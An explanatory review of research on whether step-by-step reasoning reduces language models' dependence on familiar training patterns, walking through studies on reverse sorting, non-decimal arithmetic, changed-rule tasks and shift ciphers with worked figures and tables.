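# Does step-by-step reasoning make language models rely less on familiar patterns when the input is unfamiliar?

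## What is being asked, and the terms needed to answer it

Large language models are computer programs that learn from enormous collections of text to write one word at a time. They tend to do better on words, tasks and situations that were common in that text than on rare ones. Since 2022, researchers have had them write intermediate steps before the final answer. These steps are called a chain of thought, or sometimes a rationale, and an answer with nothing written before it is called a direct answer. Steps often make answers more accurate. Whether they also make a model depend less on what was common in its training text is a separate question.

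Sorting is a simple example of this dependence. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) reports that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, sorted lists of words correctly 80% of the time in alphabetical order and 32% of the time in reverse alphabetical order. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored 76% and 15%. GPT-4's mistakes could be small. In one reversed list, its only mistake was putting "evergreen" and "exalted" ahead of "flagrant" and "fair". C4, a large public sample of web text, contains 95,942 mentions of alphabetical order and 629 of reverse alphabetical order. Numbers served as a check, because ascending and descending order appear about equally often in C4. GPT-4 scored 82% on ascending lists and 80% on descending ones, so sorting backwards does not seem to be hard in itself.

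The familiarity gap is a model's accuracy on familiar inputs minus its accuracy on matched unfamiliar ones. GPT-4's gap on these lists is 48 points, with alphabetical sorting as the familiar input and reverse sorting as the unfamiliar one.

### Why common things come out better

During training a model reads a passage up to some point and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. After "I wrote a", the words "letter" and "book" should get a high probability and "waffle" a low one. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that fix its predictions, so that the word that really came next would get a higher probability another time. To write a reply, the model draws a word from its predicted probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

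McCoy, Yao and colleagues worked out what this should do to accuracy in the 2024 journal version of the sorting paper, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*. A model looks for the most probable output given the input, and by Bayes' rule that means the output with the largest value of

P(input | output) × P(output).

P(output), the output probability, is how likely the answer is as a piece of text, regardless of the question. For a task with one right answer, it should not matter, because P(input | output) is zero for every wrong answer. But a trained model's estimates are rarely that exact, so several candidates keep some probability, and the model tends to favor the one that looks most like ordinary text. Task frequency is how often a version of a task occurs in the training text. A model trained on few examples of a task has noisier estimates of P(input |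 output), so output probability has more influence on its answer.

Both effects appeared in the experiments. GPT-4 reversed the order of a string of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence and 53% when it was an unlikely one. It translated English into the most common variant of Pig Latin with 42% accuracy and into a rare variant with 23%, although the variants differ only in the syllable added to words beginning with a vowel. The probability of the input made little difference on most tasks. The exception was giving the birthdays of public figures, which a model can only recall. McCoy and colleagues claim that rare tasks are harder for these models, not that the models cannot do them.

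Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested this idea earlier on arithmetic, in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*. They used GPT-J-6B, a small open model with public training text, so they could count how often each number occurred in it. The model was more than 20 percentage points more accurate at multiplying by 24 than by 23, which is the rarer number. They defined the performance gap as average accuracy on the most frequent tenth of the numbers minus average accuracy on the least frequent tenth. With two solved examples in the prompt, the gap was 77.6 points for multiplication and 16.8 for addition. This is a correlation, and some frequent numbers (10, 20, 50) are also easier to multiply, so frequency may not explain the whole gap. Even the "rare" numbers occurred millions of times, so familiarity is a matter of degree, and an experiment has to choose a cutoff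 for what counts as unfamiliar.

### Chains of thought and reasoning models

The method that made written steps popular changes only the prompt, the text a user gives the model. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with two prompts. Both open with a solved problem about how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with 5 and buys 2 cans of 3. The standard prompt gives only the answer, 11, while the chain-of-thought prompt also shows the working, that 2 cans of 3 make 6 and 5 + 6 = 11. Both then end with a new problem, about how many apples a cafeteria has if it had 23, used 20 and bought 6 more. Given the standard prompt, the model incorrectly answers 27. Given the chain-of-thought prompt, it imitates the example by writing that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answers 9.

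Both the content of the steps and whether they come before the answer seem to matter. When the models wrote a row of dots instead of steps, or gave their reasoning only after the answer, they did about as well as with no steps. The gains were also larger on harder problems. Accuracy more than doubled for the largest models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that take several steps, while on one-step problems it changed very little or fell. This complicates any study of familiarity, because unfamiliar problems are often harder too.

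Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, replaced the solved examples with the phrase "Let's think step by step". Adding the phrase raised the accuracy of an OpenAI model of the time from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, another set of arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, but it did not improve accuracy on commonsense questions. The two methods are not interchangeable for unfamiliar tasks, because a solved example shows the model how an unfamiliar rule works and so makes the rule a little more familiar.

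Reasoning models learn during training to write out the steps that earlier models wrote when prompted. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, which learned through reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. Its accuracy rose with the time it spent on the chain. In this kind of training, a model tries many solutions and a reward reinforces the successful ones. According to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, the Chinese company DeepSeek used a reward of 1 for a correct answer in maths and code, and 0 otherwise. Users can now often set the reasoning effort, which controls how much the model writes before answering. In OpenAI's current guide, the values can range from "none" to "max", depending on the model.

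### Three kinds of unfamiliarity

An input can have rare content, meaning that the task and its rule are familiar but the numbers, names or words are uncommon, as when 23 replaces 24 or a logic problem concerns invented people. Step-by-step reasoning may not help much with such inputs, since the rare item tends to reappear in the steps.

A familiar task can also come with a rare rule, as in reverse sorting. In *Embers of Autoregression*, GPT-4 was right 33% of the time when it had to multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but never when it had to multiply by 7/5 and add 31. A model that reasons in steps can restate the rare rule and apply it one part at a time, though the common rule may still be the more likely continuation at each step.

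Lastly, an input can be a new combination of known parts. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026) uses the example of 7 × 26, which breaks down into one-digit multiplications, multiplications by 10 and additions: 7 × 2 = 14, 14 × 10 = 140, 7 × 6 = 42, 140 + 42 = 182. A model's training data could include each of these pieces thousands of times without including 7 × 26. The case for step-by-step reasoning looks strongest with new combinations. But the model may be recalling every piece from memory, so a gain in accuracy here is compatible with heavy use of memorised patterns.

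Real tests often mix the kinds. Arithmetic in base 2 has a rare rule and rare-looking numbers at once.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

- Steps raise accuracy on unfamiliar inputs.
- Steps raise accuracy more on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones.
- Steps make the model use memorised patterns less.

Only the last is about reliance. Memorisation here means producing an answer or a step because it, or something close to it, was frequent in training, whether or not it fits the case. Accuracy can rise on unfamiliar inputs while reliance stays the same. When McCoy and colleagues had GPT-4 write out steps for shift ciphers, which are simple letter codes, its accuracy rose substantially, but task frequency and output probability still affected its performance.

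Accuracy alone cannot prove that step-by-step reasoning makes a model rely less on familiar patterns, even if the familiarity gap closes completely. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that a correct final answer does not reveal whether a model recalled it, reached it by association or searched for it through intermediate steps. In their example, a model that has seen three maths problems of some type may have to work out the fourth, while a model that has seen 10,000 may complete the next one by following a familiar pattern.

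In *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026) gave models logic problems with standard operators, such as AND and OR, and with operators under made-up names, such as TARN and DREM. The prompt defined every operator by a table of its results. On chains of five operations, GPT-4o scored 99.5% with both kinds, a familiarity gap of zero. But it wrote an average of 141 tokens for the standard operators and 343 for the new ones, and it answered the AND and OR problems with a single token. Length is only indirect evidence of how a model gets its answer, but the difference suggests that GPT-4o recalled answers for the familiar operators and worked them out for the new ones. Accuracy can also make a model's reasoning look worse than it was. Claude Sonnet 4 made 31 errors on chains of seven operations, and in all 31 the written steps were correct and only the declared answer was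 wrong.

Evidence about reliance therefore has to come from elsewhere, such as the kinds of mistakes models make. *MatheMagic* (2025) changes the rules of arithmetic and counts how often a model gives the answer that ordinary arithmetic would give. Models did so more often than chance could explain, even when shown examples of the new rules. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead scores individual tokens in a chain by how closely the model's probabilities for the 20 most likely candidates follow those candidates' frequencies in the training text. This method works only for the few models whose training text is public.

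Counting how often a model gives remembered answers can also miss much of the effect of unfamiliar input. In *MemoReason* (2026), accuracy fell by up to 15.7% when fictitious documents replaced factual ones with the same structure, yet the wrong answers rarely reproduced the real-world facts. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) presents pattern matching as a mechanism that both people and language models use in everyday reasoning. On that view, a model that writes out steps is still matching patterns, and the useful question is whether it applies common patterns where they do not fit.

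### Four cells and one number

The claim that steps help more on unfamiliar inputs is the easiest to put to a clean test. It takes four accuracies from the same model: familiar inputs (F) and unfamiliar inputs (U), each with direct answers and with steps. The change in the gap is

D = (F_steps − U_steps) − (F_direct − U_direct).

A negative D means that the gap shrank. With invented numbers:

| | Direct answer | With steps | Gain from steps |
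|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar inputs | 80% | 90% | 10 points |
| Unfamiliar inputs | 40% | 65% | 25 points |
| Familiarity gap | 40 points | 25 points | D = −15 points |

D also equals the gain on familiar inputs minus the gain on unfamiliar ones, which here is 10 − 25 = −15. If accuracy on unfamiliar inputs had risen only to 45%, steps would still have helped there, but the gap would have grown by 5 points (D = +5).

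A negative D can result simply from a ceiling effect, because accuracy on familiar inputs that starts at 95% can rise by at most 5 points. Measuring the gap on a different scale therefore sometimes changes the conclusion drawn from the same four numbers. The sorting test later ran into this ceiling. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found that o1 sorted the original lists about equally well in alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order. On harder lists, where every word began with i, it again did much better in alphabetical order.

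Direct-answer scores also need careful reading, because they can depend on the phrase used to draw out the final answer. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, Kojima and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning raised the score from 12.7% to 54.8% with one phrase and lowered it from 54.3% to 52.3% with the other.

With current models, it may be hard to get a direct answer, without step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's *Model guidance* rules out the "none" and "minimal" settings for GPT-6.1 Sol, so an experimenter can only compare less reasoning with more. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) names some models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3 32B, that can turn the chain of thought on or off with the same parameters. The Think and Instruct versions of OLMo 3.1 have different parameters, so a difference between their results could come from their training as easily as from the reasoning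 steps.

D is also subject to chance, because it combines four measured accuracies and each has its own sampling error. With 100 separate questions in every cell of the invented example, the standard error of D would be about 8.5 points, and the 95% interval would run from roughly −32 to +2. An experiment of that size could not rule out that the gap stayed the same, even though the table shows it dropping by 15 points.

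## Eleven familiar tasks with their rules changed

An early experiment measured all four accuracies on a wide range of tasks. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) took 11 familiar tasks, changed a rule in each, and compared how well models did under the usual rule and the changed one. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude 1.3 and the second-largest version of Google's PaLM-2. Far stronger models have since replaced these models, so the results are from an earlier generation.

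Wu and colleagues tested the models on ten of the tasks both with and without the phrase "Let's think step by step" in the prompt. They tested the eleventh, writing Python code, only without it. GPT-4 solved 82.5% of the coding problems in ordinary Python and 40.5% in a version that counts list positions from 1 instead of 0.

Addition in base 9 follows the same procedure as in base 10, except that you carry at nine instead of ten. The digits run from 0 to 8, and the second digit from the right counts nines. To add 25 and 38, you first add 5 and 8 to get thirteen, which is one nine and four left over, so you write 4 and carry 1. Then 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, so the answer is 64. Someone who adds in base 10 out of habit gets 63.

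Wu and colleagues used a separate set of 1,000 two-digit addition problems for each base. For the unusual bases, they kept only problems whose answer differs from the base-10 answer, so a model that always added in base 10 would score zero. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 scored 100% in base 10 and 23.4% in base 9. With it, GPT-4 scored 98.2% and 38.6%. The familiarity gap fell from 76.6 points to 59.6, so D, the change in the gap, is −17.0.

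### Did the model understand the new rule?

A model might fail in base 9 because it did not understand the instruction. To test for this, Wu and colleagues added a much simpler question to each task, called a counterfactual comprehension check, whose answer differs between the original and changed rules. For number bases, the model has to give the next number (in base 9, 20 follows 18). For Python, it has to give the result of very short commands such as "qrstu"[4], which is "u" in ordinary Python and "t" when counting starts from 1.

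GPT-4 usually passed the checks of whether it understood the changed rules. It scored 90% on the base-9 check, so it seems to have known how base 9 works, but it still got most of the sums wrong. When asked to place three objects in a room with the compass directions changed, GPT-4 stated the new directions correctly almost every time, yet it placed all three objects correctly in fewer than a third of the rooms on average.

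GPT-4's results deserve the most weight because the other models' failures are harder to interpret. Claude scored 47.5% on the base-9 check and PaLM-2 scored 53.5%. A model that ignored base 9 would score 50%, because half of the questions used numbers ending in 0, where counting in base 10 also gives the right answer. GPT-3.5 passed only 21.3% of the altered Python checks without step-by-step reasoning and 25.9% with it. In these cases, a large gap may only mean that the model did not follow the instruction. The Python check is also imperfect, since running even a short command takes some programming skill.

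### How often steps narrowed the gap

The table gives D, in percentage points, for every task that the models did both ways, calculated from the accuracies Wu and colleagues report. Where a task had several changed rules, D uses their average accuracy. A negative D means that steps narrowed the gap. Guitar and ukulele chords count as one of the eleven tasks but have separate rows. PaLM-2 did not do two of the tasks.

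| Task | What changed | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Claude 1.3 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base 8, 9, 11 or 16 | −7.4 | −2.6 | +11.1 | −8.5 |
| Working out what Python code returns | Positions count from 1 | +8.9 | +13.3 | +8.0 | n/a |
| Finding the main subject and verb | Five other word orders | −15.0 | −18.2 | −4.4 | −4.4 |
| Logic problems in English | Premises that defy common sense | −3.6 | −12.4 | +12.2 | −2.5 |
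| Placing objects in a room | Compass directions swapped, rotated or shuffled | +23.8 | −12.2 | +2.2 | −2.0 |
| Drawing objects with code | Object upside down or on its side | +10.3 | +20.3 | −13.3 | n/a |
| Guitar chords | Five altered tunings | −10.0 | +1.2 | +1.7 | −0.3 |
| Ukulele chords | Four altered tunings | −27.7 | −8.3 | +5.3 | +0.2 |
| Recalling notes of famous melodies | Other keys | −8.4 | +22.3 | −4.7 | −8.8 |
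| Judging whether chess openings are legal | Knights and bishops trade places | +10.4 | +5.6 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| The card game SET | Rule for the number on the cards reversed | −40.0 | −39.0 | −5.0 | +11.0 |

Step-by-step reasoning narrowed the gap in 23 of the 42 comparisons and widened it in 19. For GPT-4 alone, it narrowed the gap in seven and widened it in four. Many of the changes are too small to mean much, because 24 of the 42 are under 10 points and most of the tasks had only about 100 questions. On the Python task, which had 113, the standard error of D for GPT-4 is about 8 points, nearly as large as the change.

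The count also overstates the benefit of step-by-step reasoning, because in 17 of the 23 cases where the gap narrowed, accuracy on the familiar version fell. In the word-order task, the gap narrowed for all four models, but all four got worse at ordinary English. GPT-4's accuracy on ordinary English fell from 88% to 76%, while its average on the five unusual word orders rose only from 65.6% to 68.6%. In SET, GPT-3.5's gap narrowed by 39 points, mostly because its score under the normal rules dropped from 73% to 37%. Its score under the changed rule rose only from 4% to 7%.

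In a few tasks, step-by-step reasoning does seem to help with an unfamiliar rule. In the card game SET, a player looks for three cards whose color, shape, shading and number are each either all the same or all different. The changed rule required two cards to share a number and the third to differ. Under this rule, GPT-4 found the missing card 21% of the time without steps and 61% with them. It scored 100% on the normal game both ways, so it had no room to improve there, which exaggerates how much steps narrowed the gap between the two versions. Still, its score under the changed rule almost tripled. The melody task had no such ceiling. Steps raised GPT-4's score from 48.2% to 64.3% in the usual key and from 20.4% to 44.9% in other keys, although there were only 56 questions in the usual key.

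Where step-by-step reasoning widened the gap, it often improved accuracy under the usual rule but did little under the changed one. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 58.4% to 73.5% on ordinary Python, but only from 18.6% to 24.8% on a version that counts positions from 1. In chess, it rose from 73.8% to 87.8% with the normal starting position, but only from 50.0% to 53.6% with knights and bishops swapped. The chess questions were yes-or-no, so guessing would score 50%.

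### When steps made things worse

Step-by-step reasoning widened the gap between usual and changed rules most strikingly in the task of placing objects in a room. It raised GPT-4's score with the usual compass directions from 79% to 98%, the best of any model, but lowered its average with changed directions from 30.3% to 25.5%. This left GPT-4 with the largest gap of any model. When the directions were rotated by 180 degrees, it scored 9% with step-by-step reasoning, while random placement would score about 17%. A score below chance suggests a systematic mistake, such as going back to the usual directions.

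Step-by-step reasoning could also lower accuracy on familiar tasks. PaLM-2's accuracy at addition fell from 98.7% to 82.2% in base 10 and from 23.4% to 1.2% in base 16. GPT-4's accuracy at chords in the default tunings fell from 47.5% to 42.5% on guitar and from 39.8% to 20.4% on ukulele.

Wu and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The model may overthink, treating an easy task as hard because it was asked to think step by step, and so make mistakes it would otherwise avoid. Or it may have memorised which answer goes with which input without being able to derive one from the other, so it makes errors when it has to spell out the derivation.

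They did not run an experiment to separate the two explanations, but the ukulele results fit the second fairly well. Step-by-step reasoning halved GPT-4's score in the default tuning but raised its average in the altered tunings from 1.9% to 10.2%, as one would expect if GPT-4 had memorised the standard finger positions and could work out a few of the others. PaLM-2's addition results fit less well, because step-by-step reasoning lowered its accuracy in every base, including bases 9 and 11, where it had little memorised skill to lose.

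### Common and rare number bases

Without step-by-step reasoning, all four models did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are rare. GPT-4 scored 82.3% in base 8 and 63.0% in base 16, against 23.4% in base 9 and 38.4% in base 11. Closeness to base 10 doesn't explain this, since bases 9 and 11 are the closest to it. A similar pattern appeared in the guitar task, where GPT-4's best score in an altered tuning was for drop-D, a popular alternative.

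This allows a second test of familiarity that leaves out base 10. Without steps, GPT-4 scored on average 41.8 points higher in the two common bases than in the two rare ones. With steps, the gap was 19.6 points, about half as large. Much of this reduction again came from a loss in a familiar base, as accuracy in base 8 fell from 82.3% to 60.2%. But accuracy also rose by 15 points in base 9 and 18 points in base 11, which are among the clearest gains from steps in the experiment. Each score is based on 1,000 sums.

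Worked examples helped more than the phrase alone. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 up to 16 solved sums with their steps written out:

| Solved examples | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.2% | 38.6% | 98.2% | 56.5% | 74.0% |
| 1 | 97.3% | 48.1% | 99.7% | 25.7% | 49.1% |
| 4 | 99.4% | 79.7% | 99.9% | 68.4% | 70.6% |
| 16 | 99.9% | 88.4% | 99.9% | 86.9% | 88.7% |

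One example was almost enough in base 8. In base 9, the gap to base 10 shrank from 59.6 points with no examples to 11.5 with sixteen, and the gains were tapering off by then. A single example made GPT-4 worse in bases 11 and 16, possibly because these bases use letters as extra digits. All of these prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the steps from that of seeing the rule in use.

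### Harder, or only rarer?

Wu and colleagues point out that the changed rules may be harder as well as less familiar. Base 11 has an extra digit to handle, and sums in base 9 are slightly longer on average. To name a note of a melody in an unusual key, someone may first recall it in the usual key and then shift it, which takes two steps instead of one.

The sums also differ in how often they involve carrying. For bases 8 and 9, Wu and colleagues kept only sums whose answers differ from the base-10 answers, which happens only when a digit carries. About a quarter of random two-digit sums in base 10 involve no carrying. Carrying causes errors even in much newer models. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) found that frontier models become much less accurate at ordinary addition as the numbers get longer, and that misaligned digits and failed carries account for 87.9% of Claude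 Opus 4.1's errors and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. So a task can be hard for a model even when its rules haven't changed.

Still, frequency in the training text is a more natural explanation of GPT-4's results than difficulty. GPT-4 got all 1,000 base-10 sums right without step-by-step reasoning, so carrying was no obstacle at that length. It also did better in the more common bases, 8 and 16, than in bases 9 and 11, even though base 8 sums come out longer than base 9 sums and base 16 has more digits to learn than base 11.

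Another of Wu and colleagues' arguments is weaker. They take it as a sign that GPT-4 had memorised base-10 addition that, as the numbers got longer, its accuracy declined much more slowly in base 10 than in the other bases. With step-by-step reasoning, its score fell from 98.2% to 83.4% in base 10 and from 38.6% to 14.6% in base 9 when the numbers went from two digits to four. But a four-digit sum is roughly two two-digit sums in a row, and a model that gets each half right 38.6% of the time will get both right about 15% of the time. That is enough to explain the fall in base 9, while the score in base 10 fell further than the same calculation predicts.

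A later experiment, *Not What You Meant* (2026), controls difficulty more directly. It tests whether models can apply a stated rule for what "not" means in small logic programs. Weaker models did well on the control programs, but their accuracy fell by up to about 50 points on programs of the same size where different readings of "not" give different results. Making the programs larger did not consistently lower accuracy, so the rule seems to have caused the errors, at least for those models.

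### Changed rules in newer models

In the closest newer counterpart to Wu and colleagues' design, *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models short computer programs with a full set of formal rules for running them, and asked for the final value of every variable. In one version, familiar symbols swapped meanings, so that + meant subtraction. In another, letters from the ancient Caucasian Albanian script replaced the familiar symbols. In a preliminary test, most models scored close to 100% at matching each formal rule to a description in plain English.

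They ran four models with and without written steps. For Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, steps raised accuracy from 29% to 75% with the standard symbols and from 12% to 56% with the new ones. With swapped symbols, it scored 4% without steps and 3% with them. The other three models showed much the same pattern. The researchers wrote the rules in two notations, which gave 16 comparisons between standard and changed symbols. Steps widened the accuracy gap in all 16, by 37 to 56 points for swapped symbols and by 2 to 22 points for new ones.

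This is the clearest evidence so far that step-by-step reasoning can improve performance on unfamiliar inputs while widening the gap between familiar and unfamiliar ones. It also suggests that models handle an unfamiliar symbol more easily than a familiar one whose meaning has changed. A plausible reason is that a model is still more likely to continue with addition each time a + sign appears.

In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) followed up with an easier task, in which models say whether a program runs and, if not, which rule it breaks. On short programs written by people, testing seven models in two notations gave 14 comparisons for each kind of change. With swapped symbols, step-by-step reasoning widened the gap in ten comparisons and narrowed it in four. With new symbols, it narrowed the gap in 11, widened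 it in two and left it unchanged in one. The result for new symbols was therefore the reverse of the result on the harder task, while the result for swapped symbols stayed mostly negative.

The results with new symbols also varied a lot by model. In one notation, step-by-step reasoning raised the score of Ministral 3 14B, a small model from the French company Mistral, from 32% to 91% with new symbols and from 90% to 99% with standard ones. The standard score had little room to rise, but the gap between the two scores also narrowed on much longer programs, where there was more room, from 41 points to 22. On the same programs, step-by-step reasoning widened the gap for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder 32B from 23 points to 49.

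Reasoning models do better, and the strongest nearly close the gap on short programs. In one of Thimmaiah and colleagues' notations, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 100% with standard symbols and 41% with swapped ones, GPT-5-mini scored 99% and 79%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 100% and 97%. These programs had a median length of 19 lines. On computer-generated programs with a median of 794 lines, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 69% and 26%, so its near-zero gap on the short programs was partly because those programs were easy. None of these models was tested without reasoning, so the results don't show how much of the improvement comes from the written steps.

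Training a model to reason does not reliably remove the problem either. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports that two small models trained with reinforcement learning did worse on problems whose rules contradict what the models had learned. One fell from 74.8% to 41.2%, and the other from 64.2% to 36.0%.

In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) also tested models on number bases. They gave eight open reasoning models addition and multiplication problems in bases 7 and 10, with 32 attempts at each problem. Every model solved every base-10 addition problem at least once, even with ten-digit numbers. The smallest, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, got three-digit sums in base 7 right only 8% of the time on its first attempt, but it solved 98% of them within 32 attempts. A model with low accuracy on an unfamiliar rule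 may therefore be able to apply the rule but seldom do so. Base-7 multiplication was harder, and on average 40% of those problems remained unsolved after 32 attempts.

Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, tested small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought with base-7 questions such as 6 + 3 (which is 12 in base 7). By default, the models mostly worked straight through the sum without checking it. Making the reply begin with a word like "Okay" led them to reason for longer and go back over their steps, which raised accuracy by up to 60%. On questions about capital cities, the same models tended to reason at length by default and did better when made to answer briefly. Longer reasoning was therefore more helpful on the task with the unfamiliar rule, as one would hope. But addition and recalling a capital are different tasks, so the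 comparison does not show how longer reasoning would affect the gap in accuracy between base 7 and base 10.

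## Shift ciphers and other text puzzles, from GPT-4 to o1

Number bases other than 10 are rarer and may also be harder, so a low score on them could have either cause. Shift ciphers help separate these causes. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, starting again at a after z. With a shift of 3, "cat" becomes "fdw". To decode a message, you move each letter back by the same number.

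For example, "fgnl" is a word encoded with a shift of 13. The first letter, f, is the 6th in the alphabet, and moving back 13 places wraps past a to the 19th letter, s. In the same way, g becomes t, n becomes a and l becomes y, so the word is "stay".

A shift of n can be undone by moving each letter back n places or forward 26 − n, so a shift of 25 takes only one move per letter. The shorter of the two routes is longest when n is 13, so 13 should be the hardest shift for a model that counts through the alphabet. But 13 is also by far the most common shift in web text, because people in online forums use it, under the name rot-13, to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions. Shifts of 1 and 3 are easy and often appear in tutorials, so a high score on them could come from either ease or familiarity, whereas ease is a much less likely explanation for a high score at 13.

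### GPT-4 on 25 shifts

Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, used these ciphers to study what determines a model's accuracy when it writes out steps. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the largest Llama 3.1, which were strong models at the time but have since been replaced. The models had to decode single seven-letter words at every shift from 1 to 25.

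The researchers also varied output probability. They used GPT-2, a small early OpenAI model, to estimate how likely each word was to follow "The word is", and sorted the words into five bins by that estimate. The most likely bin contains words such as "mariner", "shrines" and "paywall", and the least likely contains strings such as "xcbrouw". Every word consists of a three-letter token and a four-letter token, so GPT-4 splits up the words the same way in every bin. With 100 test words per bin and 25 shifts, there were 12,500 questions.

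Each prompt explained the cipher and gave one solved example, the word "stay". The direct prompt showed only the answer, while the step-by-step prompt showed each letter decoded on its own line and then the letters put together. GPT-4 scored zero on most shifts when it answered directly and averaged 32% when it worked step by step.

GPT-4 did almost perfectly on the same task with numbers instead of letters. The prompt gave a sequence such as 5, 6, 13, 11 and the formula for shifting each number, and the answer was another sequence. Most of the few errors came from replies that reached the length limit. Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 had the reasoning ability the cipher requires, and that a model applying the rule mechanically would have done just as well with letters.

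Working with letters also requires knowing each letter's position in the alphabet. Another prompt largely removed this difficulty by giving GPT-4 both the positions and the formula. GPT-4 did better with this prompt than with the plain letter-by-letter one, but its accuracy still depended on the shift and still jumped at 13.

The test is less useful for measuring how steps change the familiarity gap, because of a floor effect. If a model scores zero on both common words and nonsense strings when it answers directly, the gap starts at zero, and any uneven gain from steps will create one. Llama 3.1 also wrote out steps when the prompt didn't ask for them, so it had no true direct-answer score. But the experiment can show which kinds of familiarity still matter once a model writes out its steps. Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 showed similar overall trends to GPT-4, but the closer analysis covers only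 GPT-4.

### What predicts a correct answer

With steps, GPT-4's accuracy fell as the shift rose from 1 to 12, jumped at 13, and recovered as the shift approached 25. To separate the influences, Prabhakar and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a correct answer change with each factor while the other factors stay fixed. If p is the probability of a correct answer, the model has the form

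log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃ + b₄x₄ + b₅x₅,

where the x's are the five predictors in this table and the b's are the weights that fit the results best.

| Predictor | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Log probability of the correct answer | Whether GPT-4 favors likely text |
| Frequency of the shift in C4 | Whether GPT-4 benefits from having seen that shift in training |
| Size of the shift | Whether errors build up as GPT-4 counts backward |
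| Smaller of the shift and 26 minus the shift | Whether errors build up along the shorter route |
| Log probability of the encoded word | Nothing of direct interest (a control) |

The first four had statistically significant effects, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁵. The effects of answer probability and shift frequency show that familiarity still mattered when GPT-4 wrote out steps. The effect of distance suggests that GPT-4 also did something like counting through the alphabet, with some chance of a mistake at each letter. Prabhakar and colleagues call this mixture "probabilistic, memorization-influenced noisy reasoning".

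The frequency result is less certain than its tiny p-values suggest. The 12,500 answers come from the same 500 words at only 25 shifts, one of which is far more common than the others. Much of the evidence for a frequency effect therefore comes from the jump at that one shift.

A shift of 13 is also special because moving a letter forward or backward gives the same result, which the regression doesn't account for. GPT-4 sometimes moved letters in the wrong direction. When the shift was 22, for example, many of the letters in its steps were what a shift of 4 would give. Some of the jump at 13 could come from this mistake being harmless there, but we can't tell how much from the overall scores.

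### Final answers that depart from the steps

Each step gives one letter, so researchers can score the steps separately from the final answer. Prabhakar and colleagues did this in detail for shifts of 4 and 13, using the most likely words and the least likely strings. The table shows the results out of 100 for each group.

| | Steps right | Final answer right | Steps right, answer wrong | Steps wrong, answer right |
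|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift 4, common words | 26 | 53 | 7 | 34 |
| Shift 4, nonsense strings | 21 | 8 | 14 | 1 |
| Shift 13, common words | 16 | 70 | 1 | 55 |
| Shift 13, nonsense strings | 16 | 26 | 9 | 19 |

Whether the answer was a familiar word had little effect on GPT-4's steps but a large effect on its final answers. At shift 13, GPT-4 got the steps right in 16 out of 100 cases for common words and the same number for nonsense strings, so a simple program that joined up the letters from those steps would have had no familiarity gap. GPT-4's own final answers were right in 70 cases for common words and 26 for nonsense strings, a gap of 44 points. At shift 4, the gap was 5 points in the steps and 45 in the final answers.

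With 100 words per group, the 95% interval at shift 13 is about 32 to 56 points for the gap in answers and about −10 to +10 points for the gap in steps. Chance alone can't explain this contrast, although it comes from a single run of one model.

A likely explanation is that GPT-4 corrected errors in its decoded letters by guessing the word they resembled, as a person would guess "mariner" from "maqiner". At shift 13, it reached the right common word after 55 of its 84 wrong chains. A chain counts as wrong if any of its seven letters is wrong. If errors on different letters are independent, getting all seven right 16% of the time means getting each letter right about 77% of the time, so a wrong chain would contain about two wrong letters on average.

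The same habit causes errors on nonsense strings. In Prabhakar and colleagues' example, a model correctly decodes the letters S, T, A, Z and then answers STAY. At shift 4, GPT-4 wrote 21 correct reasoning chains for nonsense strings but gave the right answer after only 7 of them. Its only other right answer followed a wrong chain.

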